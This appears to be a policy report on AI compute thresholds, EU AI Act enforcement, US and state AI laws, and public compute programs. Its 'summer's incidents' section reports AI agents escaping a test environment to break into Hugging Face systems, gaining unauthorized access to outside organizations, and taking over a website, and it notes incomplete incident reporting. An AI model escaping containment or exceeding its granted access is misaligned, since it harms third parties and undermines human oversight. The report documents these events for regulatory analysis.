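On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats advanced AI mainly as a cybersecurity issue and contains no compute threshold. The National Security Agency leads work on classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for deciding whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order didn't define that term but gave the agencies until August 1 to do so.

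The administration had been reluctant. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* attributes the change of course partly to Anthropic, which announced in April that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House had planned to sign an order in May but postponed it, and Trump said he worried that it would weaken the American lead over China. The final order allows the government 30 days to examine a model, down from up to 90 in the earlier draft.

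Accounts differ on when those 30 days fall. NHPR says they come before public release, while the Congressional Research Service says they come before a company shares the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The second reading would let the government see the model earlier. Participation is voluntary under either reading, and the order bars using its review provisions to create a mandatory license or permit.

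A capability test can identify a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, but it can't cover planned training because it needs a trained model. Companies also can't plan around a threshold that is classified. The government asked about planned training and biological weapons under the 2023 order, and it asks about finished models and cyberattacks under the 2026 order.

The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days prove too short. It also noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That was a much stronger intervention than any known to have followed from the 10^26 threshold, and no federal compute threshold was in force at the time.

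### The EU's first year

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could penalize violations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must have technical documentation and a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

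A provider that put its model on the market before August 2, 2025 generally has until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The extra time applies to GPT-4 and most of the other models the drafters had in mind when they chose the 10^25 threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Office expects developers to estimate total compute before a large run starts, because they reserve computing capacity well in advance. A notification can therefore be due while the model is still in training. The 2023 US order similarly required reports on planned runs. A developer that unsuccessfully contests its classification must still meet all the obligations.

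Most companies have chosen to comply through a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one written for systemic-risk models. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

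During that first year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reports that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were following it. This is the regulator's own account, and outsiders could not observe the process.

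*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not seem to have appeared on the Commission's website. Without it, researchers and customers can only guess which developers have notified the Commission, which have contested their classification, and whether the Commission has designated any models on its own initiative.

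### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, require access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a company can be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Before ordering a company to act, the office normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

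The AI Office has few staff for this work. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, who advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and can alert the office to new dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on another provider's model and suspect that provider of breaking the rules.

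The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, contrasted the requests with the previous year's very cooperative supervision in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed copyright rules, a duty that does not depend on the compute threshold. A smaller, unnamed group of developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, wanted to know how these companies kept people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside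 evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

#### The summer's incidents

The requests followed several cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organizations' computers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

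OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company hadn't filed a formal report on an earlier episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the May episode public in September. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the allegation.

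Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident in May, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was investigating and had received an incident report from OpenAI. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, understood the report to be about the website. Eleven days after Regnier spoke, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had never reported that incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report.

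The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves it rather unclear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly, which matters for judging the threshold because the duty applies only to systemic-risk models. The duty led to a report to the regulator in the Hugging Face case, but after the RubyGems incident the regulator had only a public account by outsiders and no formal report, even though OpenAI was plainly a company the threshold was meant to cover.

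On September 11, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Next Web, which published the article, had not verified the report, and Virkkunen didn't name the companies.

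Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. If the exemption is broad, a developer would have to notify the Commission that it was training a very large model but might not have to report what the model did during tests. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

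As of early December 2026, the Commission wasn't known to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator that has to gather evidence before acting. The questions it has asked are already more than the American system is publicly known to have produced, but part of the difference is that the Commission talks publicly about its requests.

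### How many models are above the lines

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model above 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. Far fewer had passed 10^26, and Grok 3 was apparently the first to do so. Both totals have certainly grown since then, but they are hard to update because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI often estimates it from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

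In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published the forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute used to train AI models each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years. Their median forecast was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 models, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

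Going from about 30 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 would mean an average of nearly 40 new ones a year, and Kumar and Manning expected the number added to grow each year. The intervals are wide because small differences in the growth of computing power add up over several years, and because developers could change how they divide their computing power among models. If a few companies put nearly all of it into enormous training runs, fewer models would exceed the threshold than if the same total were spread more evenly.

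The number of regulated companies will rise more slowly than the number of models, because a developer may release several models above the threshold in a year. The developer can use much of the same safety framework and many of the same staff for all of them. The regulator saves less work, since each model may need its own evaluation. If 165 models were in the EU's class and the AI Office still had 40 people working on safety, each person would have about four models.

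### The dispute over raising the EU threshold

France accepted the AI Act in February 2024 after securing regular updates of the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral had already crossed the threshold in 2024 with Mistral Large 2, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded that model.

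Some people who worry about severe risks also want the threshold revised. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, supported revising it together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Act already allows rebuttal, so the proposal was presumably for a clearer or easier process. A regulator with a few dozen safety staff might protect the public better by concentrating on the ten most capable models than by reading documents about a hundred others.

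The Commission can make the change itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block but don't have to negotiate. It could raise the number or add further thresholds. The European Commission says the purpose of any update is to continue "to single out the most advanced models". As some of the groundwork, its research center released six outside studies in October 2025, including one on compute thresholds and others on measuring a model's capabilities and its reach among users (European Commission, 2025).

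It had still not committed to updating the threshold by the following spring. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, and described a tension between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules. A company that had hired staff and written a safety framework for a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have done much of that work for nothing if the threshold rose to 10^26 a few months later.

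Raising the threshold could also reduce safety, because models trained with 10^25 FLOP keep getting more capable. The threshold should rise with the largest training runs if its purpose is to watch the frontier, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the purpose is to catch every model that can do serious damage. The Act's wording supports the first purpose by comparing a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, but its list of systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, supports the second equally well.

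Kumar and Manning's figures suggest that a single increase wouldn't achieve much. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would cut the median forecast for the end of 2028 from 165 models to 81, still far more than were above 10^25 when the dispute began. They also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Under that rule, the median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer's duties would then depend on how much compute its largest competitor had just used, which the developer might not know.

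The summer's incidents don't settle the dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly be above any threshold the Commission might choose. With a higher threshold, the AI Office would have had the same duties to enforce against them. The choice matters mainly for companies like Mistral and for open models that many other firms adapt.

### Penalties and first cases elsewhere

The maximum penalties differ by several orders of magnitude.

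| Rule | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | $10,000 fine and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; most older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
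| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In effect since January 22, 2026; no fines for at least the first year |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine won't deter such a company by itself. California relies more on publicity and on the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the attorney general, the only official who can seek the penalty. The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report about it but risks no fine under the act if it doesn't.

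The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's own safety framework then required protections against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI answered that the framework required those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general isn't known to have brought a case.

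Large developers write the frameworks they must follow, so disputes about violations are likely to be about what a company meant. A developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Still, the law allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of a legal violation rather than only a broken promise.

California's incident rules are narrower than the EU's. Most reportable events involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in an evaluation, so OpenAI may not have had to report it to California. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will begin publishing anonymous yearly summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell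 whether it has received any reports.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers. Its duties haven't started, so there are no cases yet. Companies that already follow California's law will mostly need to adjust to New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its disclosure statement.

South Korea's penalty is even weaker than the amount suggests. If a developer fails to manage its model's risks, the science ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only for disobeying that order. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect, so the earliest possible fine would be in January 2027. No developer is publicly known to have submitted the risk report that the act requires for models above the Korean threshold.

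## What the public compute programs delivered

By December 2026 the EU had a network of working public supercomputers, and NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects in the United States. South Korea's government had secured thousands of AI chips, and New York's universities shared a small cluster. California's CalCompute had no machines or users. The EU's AI gigafactories, by far the most expensive of these plans, were still at the bidding stage.

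Governments often report how much investment a program should attract and how many projects it has supported, but these figures are poor measures of whether researchers got the computing power they needed. More useful evidence includes how much money a government has committed, which machines are running, how many applicants it turned away and what research resulted. Some of this information isn't public for any of the programs. The table counts GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI computing.

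| Program | Public money | Machines | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for an operations center; agencies and companies contribute the computing | Federal supercomputers and commercial clouds | More than 800 research projects since January 2024 |
| EuroHPC, including AI factories | About €1.2 billion budgeted for buying supercomputers | 30,324 GPUs in October 2025, with more since | 2,334 projects by late 2025, including many outside AI |
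| EU AI gigafactories | About €1 billion of EU money committed | None | None |
| CalCompute | None as of May 2026 | None | None |
| Empire AI | Up to $275 million promised by the state in 2024 | One small cluster, with a larger one announced in 2025 | Member universities and institutes |
| South Korea | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) for chips in 2025 | About 10,000 chips secured | 52 government projects in the spring 2026 allocation |

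### Money announced and money committed

The task force that planned NAIRR estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress has not set up that version. Lawmakers from both parties introduced bills to make NAIRR permanent, but none had passed by September 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. Science officials in the Biden administration had argued that such a law was important because a full NAIRR would cost so much.

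The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). NSF kept it going and in September 2026 awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The center's tasks include building a single website for NAIRR's resources, training and supporting users, and coordinating the agencies and companies that supply the computing (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

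The award averages $7 million a year. Under NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the center can't spend the money on the hardware behind researchers' projects. It also can't fund its own research or run competitions to add new resources. The $35 million isn't directly comparable to the task force's $2.6 billion, because federal agencies pay for their supercomputers from other budgets. But most of the task force's money was for new resources, whereas the center mainly organizes resources that others provide.

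An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency would fund the center from its normal appropriations. NSF therefore didn't have to wait for a special law, but the center must compete with the agency's other work whenever money is short. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

By May 2026 California's legislature hadn't provided the $2.5 million needed to plan CalCompute, roughly what the NAIRR center will receive every four months. The plan is therefore very unlikely to be ready by January 1, 2027. The San Diego center belongs to the University of California, the preferred host for CalCompute, so the university is helping to run a national program before the state has built its own.

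New York has put up much more money. Governor Hochul presented Empire AI as a project of more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from member institutions and private donors. But Nagar and Eaves found few public details about the project in August 2025.

South Korea bought chips quickly but had trouble with its larger project, the National AI Computing Center. The government wanted to develop it with private companies in a joint venture costing up to 2.5 trillion won. Two tenders in spring 2025 drew no bidders, partly because the public side would have held 51% of the venture. The government relaxed the terms, and that October a group led by Samsung SDS submitted the only bid. The plan was for 15,000 advanced chips by 2028.

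Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that the center was also on the agenda at the first meeting of the government's National AI Strategy Committee in September 2025. Lee reports a further 8.6 trillion won for research and development in strategic technologies, but that sum covers many fields, so it shouldn't count as public compute.

Estimates of EuroHPC's spending vary widely depending on what they include. EuroHPC JU's March 2026 presentation, *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, puts overall investment in supercomputers and AI factories at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. It reports that the AI factories and their antennas, smaller centers that widen regional access, have "mobilised" €2.6 billion. The budgets for buying machines listed in Axner's *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026) total €1.23 billion, of which the EU pays 47%. That total excludes running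 costs and may not cover all of the newer AI machines, but it is the closest of these figures to the amount budgeted for hardware.

### The gigafactory tender

The Commission's 2025 call for expressions of interest in building gigafactories drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026). Respondents did not yet have to commit any money. Von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming".

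The EU launched the formal call for up to seven sites on July 30, 2026, a little later than the spring date EuroHPC had planned. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists the minimum sizes: 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. In March, EuroHPC had described a gigafactory as having more than 100,000. Under the new minimums, all seven sites together would hold at least 600,000 chips, about twenty times as many as EuroHPC had running in October 2025.

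The Commission expects €30 billion of investment, with at least €20 billion from private companies and up to €10 billion from the EU and member states. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the EU was offering €10 billion, but the public share is less certain than that suggests. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article based on the tender documents, explains that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on the long-term budget that starts in 2028, which the member states hadn't agreed on when the call opened.

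The EU has committed about 3% of the €30 billion. Participating governments must at least match that contribution, which would bring the total to about 7% or more.

The EU and the participating governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, so none of this money pays for construction. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure. If that infrastructure costs €3 billion, the EU could promise to buy up to €510 million of computing time, and the participating governments would have to promise at least as much as the EU. The private partners would still have to finance the whole site up front, though a guaranteed customer should make it easier for them to borrow.

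Under this arrangement, taxpayers pay nothing if a site never opens, but public money can't be used to rescue a project that fails to find private investors. The regulation behind the gigafactories also allowed a more direct approach, in which the EU and member states would contribute to the cost of the equipment.

Up to four sites could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU over two phases, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. That would leave about €3 billion for the three larger sites.

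#### Missed deadlines

Bids were due on November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because the original deadline was three weeks away and groups often submit complicated bids at the last moment.

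The second delay came on November 5, when EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the change was meant to let all member states finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Eighteen governments had signed the joint procurement agreement by July, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported, but some evidently hadn't secured the money.

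The national contributions announced so far are modest. Portugal offered up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. These sums might be enough for the first phase, when €1 billion of EU money split among seven sites would be about €143 million each, but they are much too small for the second, when the EU hopes to spend four times as much.

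At least one serious group has come forward. In mid-November, Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda announced a joint bid for a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, though they hadn't yet chosen the Swedish location (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a late draft of the gigafactory rules, also requires one location in a multi-site plan to be as large as a gigafactory by itself.

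Bids for the other lot closed on December 3, and EuroHPC hasn't announced how many it received. It planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites operating within 18 months, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to serve anyone before the second half of 2028. By then the AI Act's enforcement powers will be two years old. European start-ups that the Act covers have had to comply from the start, without the largest machines meant to help them.

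### Machines running

EuroHPC's existing machines are its strongest achievement. In October 2025 it had eight operating supercomputers with 30,324 GPUs (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*). Three newer systems, JUPITER in Germany, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden, were due to add 27,104 more. By November 2026 JUPITER ranked fifth on the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and an upgrade of Italy's Leonardo had joined the list.

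Some official counts include machines that aren't running yet. In July, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) described 12 supercomputers as deployed, including Alice Recoque in France. Four months later, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) said Alice Recoque would arrive in 2027.

EuroHPC has selected 19 centers as AI factories and plans 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade for them. It expected the factories to open gradually during 2026. A factory can offer advice, training and time on an older machine before its own arrives, so 19 factories doesn't mean 19 new supercomputers. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves described a plan for 15 factories and nine new machines, so the EU has been adding to its plans faster than suppliers can deliver.

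NAIRR has no large machine of its own. Nagar and Eaves estimated its total computing power at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly equal to 5,000 H100 chips. That is about a twentieth of the cluster xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Thousands of researchers and students share NAIRR's capacity, and Nagar and Eaves judged it probably too small for American researchers' needs. It has presumably grown since their estimate, but NSF hasn't published a comparable total.

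EuroHPC has six times as many chips as NAIRR but not necessarily six times the capacity, because many of its GPUs are older and slower than the H100. Much of its machines' time also goes to climate models, materials science and other non-AI work.

Empire AI's first machine, Alpha, has roughly a hundred H100s at the University at Buffalo. In 2025 the consortium announced a successor with 288 newer chips. Either machine is a big improvement for a university laboratory with a handful of GPUs, though a single well-funded start-up might rent about as many chips as Alpha has.

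South Korea's pool of about 10,000 chips is larger than NAIRR's estimated capacity and serves a much smaller country. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, but only the government's share of up to 50,000 could become public compute. Most of the rest are for large companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

### Who got access

NAIRR's reach has grown quickly. According to NSF, the pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators with computing and other resources in its first 18 months. Bruch reports that the total had reached about 900, across all 50 states, after two and a half years. The average number added each month roughly doubled, from about 22 in the first 18 months to about 42 in the following year. NSF gave a slightly lower total of more than 800 when it announced the operations center, probably because it counted only research projects.

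EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects by late 2025. A node is one server in a supercomputer, often with four GPUs, and a node hour is the use of one node for an hour. The average project received about 62,000 node hours, but allocations vary widely, from small ones for testing code to a large part of a supercomputer for a year.

How long applicants wait also depends on how much they ask for.

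| Access route | Purpose | Stated waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Playground and Fast Lane | Small and medium AI projects by companies | A few days |
| Benchmark and Development | Testing and writing code | Two weeks after a monthly deadline |
| AI and Data-Intensive | Scientific AI projects | One month for review |
| Regular | Large scientific projects | Four months for review |
| Extreme Scale | The very largest projects | Six months for review |

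The large routes have only two deadlines a year. A scientist who just misses a deadline for regular access could wait six months for the next one and another four for a decision. New models appear every few weeks in this field, so a doctoral student might reasonably choose a smaller question rather than wait ten months.

EuroHPC offers companies faster access. EuroHPC JU (2025) promised that start-ups using the Playground and Fast Lane routes could begin work within a few days, but only a record of actual applications would show how often it meets that target. Bayern Innovativ, the Bavarian state's innovation agency, explains that Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU hours for up to three months, free for start-ups and small firms. That is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. A firm that needs more must apply for large-scale access.

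Scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects apply to EuroHPC through a research route, while other companies use the industrial routes. But its totals of projects and node hours don't show how much went to start-ups, which the AI factories are supposed to favor. The totals also go back to 2021, before anyone had proposed AI factories, so they can't measure what the newer program added.

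#### Demand turned away

Users appear to want more computing than the programs can supply. EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* warns applicants that high demand may limit the availability of some machines. NSF says the pilot demonstrated demand for a national resource, but it doesn't report how many applicants it rejected or what share of their requested computing successful applicants received.

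Those two numbers would be the best simple test of whether a program is large enough, though an imperfect one. People request more compute when it is free, which exaggerates shortages, but researchers who expect to be rejected don't apply, which hides some of the unmet need. Outsiders can't judge either effect if a program publishes only its successful applications.

In South Korea, the chances that academics and small firms can use the government's chips depend mainly on how many are left over from the ministries' own projects.

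### Dependence on companies

NAIRR relies on private donors more than any other program does. In September 2025, NSF counted 28 private partners and 14 other federal agencies, all contributing resources in kind. The number of private partners has stayed at around 26 to 28, but it is a poor guide to how much each one gives. When the pilot opened, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together, these two pledges exceed the budget of the new operations center.

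A company can reduce its donation when a pledge runs out, and NSF cannot make it renew. A donor can also decide what its gift is for. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. The credits paid for outside scrutiny that would complement a compute threshold, but OpenAI was itself under scrutiny, and it chose the subject and controlled the supply of credits. There is no public evidence that a NAIRR donor has tried to suppress unwelcome findings, but nobody seems to have studied the question.

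The operations center could make NAIRR slightly less dependent on donors. Its partner, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, also leads the NSF-funded Leadership-Class Computing Facility. Bruch reports that Dan Stanzione, the Texas center's executive director, expects that facility to provide the computing NAIRR users need for large projects. More federal hardware would make the loss of any one donor less serious.

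EuroHPC is nearly the opposite case, since public bodies own its supercomputers and no company can withdraw them. The gigafactories would change this, because private consortia will own and operate them and governments will be customers. The tender also allows the largest cloud companies to act as anchor customers, whose early contracts make a site financially viable. Open Future points out that these companies may keep control over the capacity they buy, and that the services they run on it may not have to meet the site's rules on European sovereignty.

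The Commission has a practical reason for allowing this, since European start-ups and universities may not need 100,000 chips on the day a site opens, and idle chips lose value quickly. Bidders that depend on a few large customers must present a plan with deadlines for attracting others. Even so, the AI Now Institute's 2021 warning that public compute would strengthen the largest technology companies applies more to the gigafactories than to the AI factories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) observed that most of the chips will also come from American suppliers.

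### Research results and audits

NSF credits the NAIRR pilot with enabling work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". This is plausible, but the number of projects can't confirm it. A project that received $500 of cloud credits may count the same as one that used a supercomputer for a year, and an abandoned project counts the same as one that published a result. Some of the researchers would also have found computing elsewhere, perhaps by renting it or borrowing it from a colleague.

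A better method would compare applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in quality, so later differences in their publications, software or funding would probably be due to the allocation. EuroHPC already puts its larger applications through peer review, so it should have most of the necessary records. More than two and a half years after the NAIRR pilot began, NSF has asked the NAIRR operations center to establish "success metrics".

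Individual results are easier to find. EuroHPC supported the training of European language models through the AI-BOOST project, which ran the Large AI Grand Challenge. The four winning start-ups shared 8 million GPU hours. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, used its 2 million hours on LUMI to train a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, which it released in September 2025. Tilde might not have been able to afford this by itself. But its model is only one example from more than two thousand projects, and EuroHPC naturally publicizes the ones that went well.

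Researchers also need money to pay staff, and free computing time is of little use without it. The AI Now Institute made a related point in 2021, when it asked the government to fund research fellowships instead of a computing program. In April 2025, according to GovExec, NSF began canceling large numbers of grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, including some for work on detecting deepfakes and advancing AI.

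Surveys don't yet fill the gap. The survey in which most academics said computing wasn't their main constraint took place before the NAIRR pilot opened and asked about researchers' needs in general. EuroHPC JU's *Publications* lists a June 2026 study of what academic, public and industrial users require from supercomputing, not whether they received it. In South Korea, Lee reports, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups in December 2025, and 98% said they weren't ready to comply with the AI Basic Act. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey on whether such firms could get public chips.

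Auditors have so far examined the EU's management more than its results. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, criticized the Commission's AI policy for poor coordination, weak monitoring of projects and a lack of investment aimed at measurable goals, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. That report came before the first AI factories, so its criticism concerns how the Commission ran earlier programs. In October 2025 the auditors approved the 2024 accounts of all the EU's joint undertakings, including EuroHPC, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). Approval means that the accounts were reliable and the payments followed the rules, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the supercomputers.

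The first audit of results should come in 2027. The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* lists a special report on whether EU-funded supercomputers, data centers and related technologies are "effectively supporting the growth of the European AI industry". A second report will examine whether joint undertakings raise as much money from companies and member states as they should, the main assumption behind the gigafactories. Both reports focus mostly on industry and finance, so academic users may have to wait longer for an independent assessment.

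## Whether subsidized compute stays below the thresholds

Most subsidized users get far too little computing power to reach any compute threshold. A research grant of 10,000 chip-hours provides about one seven-thousandth of the 10^26 operations at which the Californian and Korean duties can begin. A few very large European projects are exceptions because the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. One of them, a language model that the European Commission chose to support in June 2026, has enough public computing time that it could end up above or below that threshold.

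### The calculation

The training compute a machine can deliver depends on four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act contain the same formula, and developers already use it to check which duties they have. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting existing large models for national use, applies the formula to each stage of training.

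An H100-class chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% of the peak is a reasonably good result. At that rate, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and a 10,000 chip-hour grant provides about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and reaching 10^26 takes about 70 million. At €2 per chip-hour, the price that *EngGPT2* (2026) assumes for its own training, those runs would cost about €14 million and €140 million.

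The table shows how long entire machines would take to reach the thresholds if they did nothing else. The last column uses the B200, a newer Nvidia chip whose peak speed *Thomson* gives as 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Machine | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^26 with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips (about the size of South Korea's pool) | 29 days | 289 days | 129 days |
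| 25,000 chips (the largest AI factories) | 12 days | 116 days | 51 days |
| 100,000 chips (a large gigafactory) | 3 days | 29 days | 13 days |

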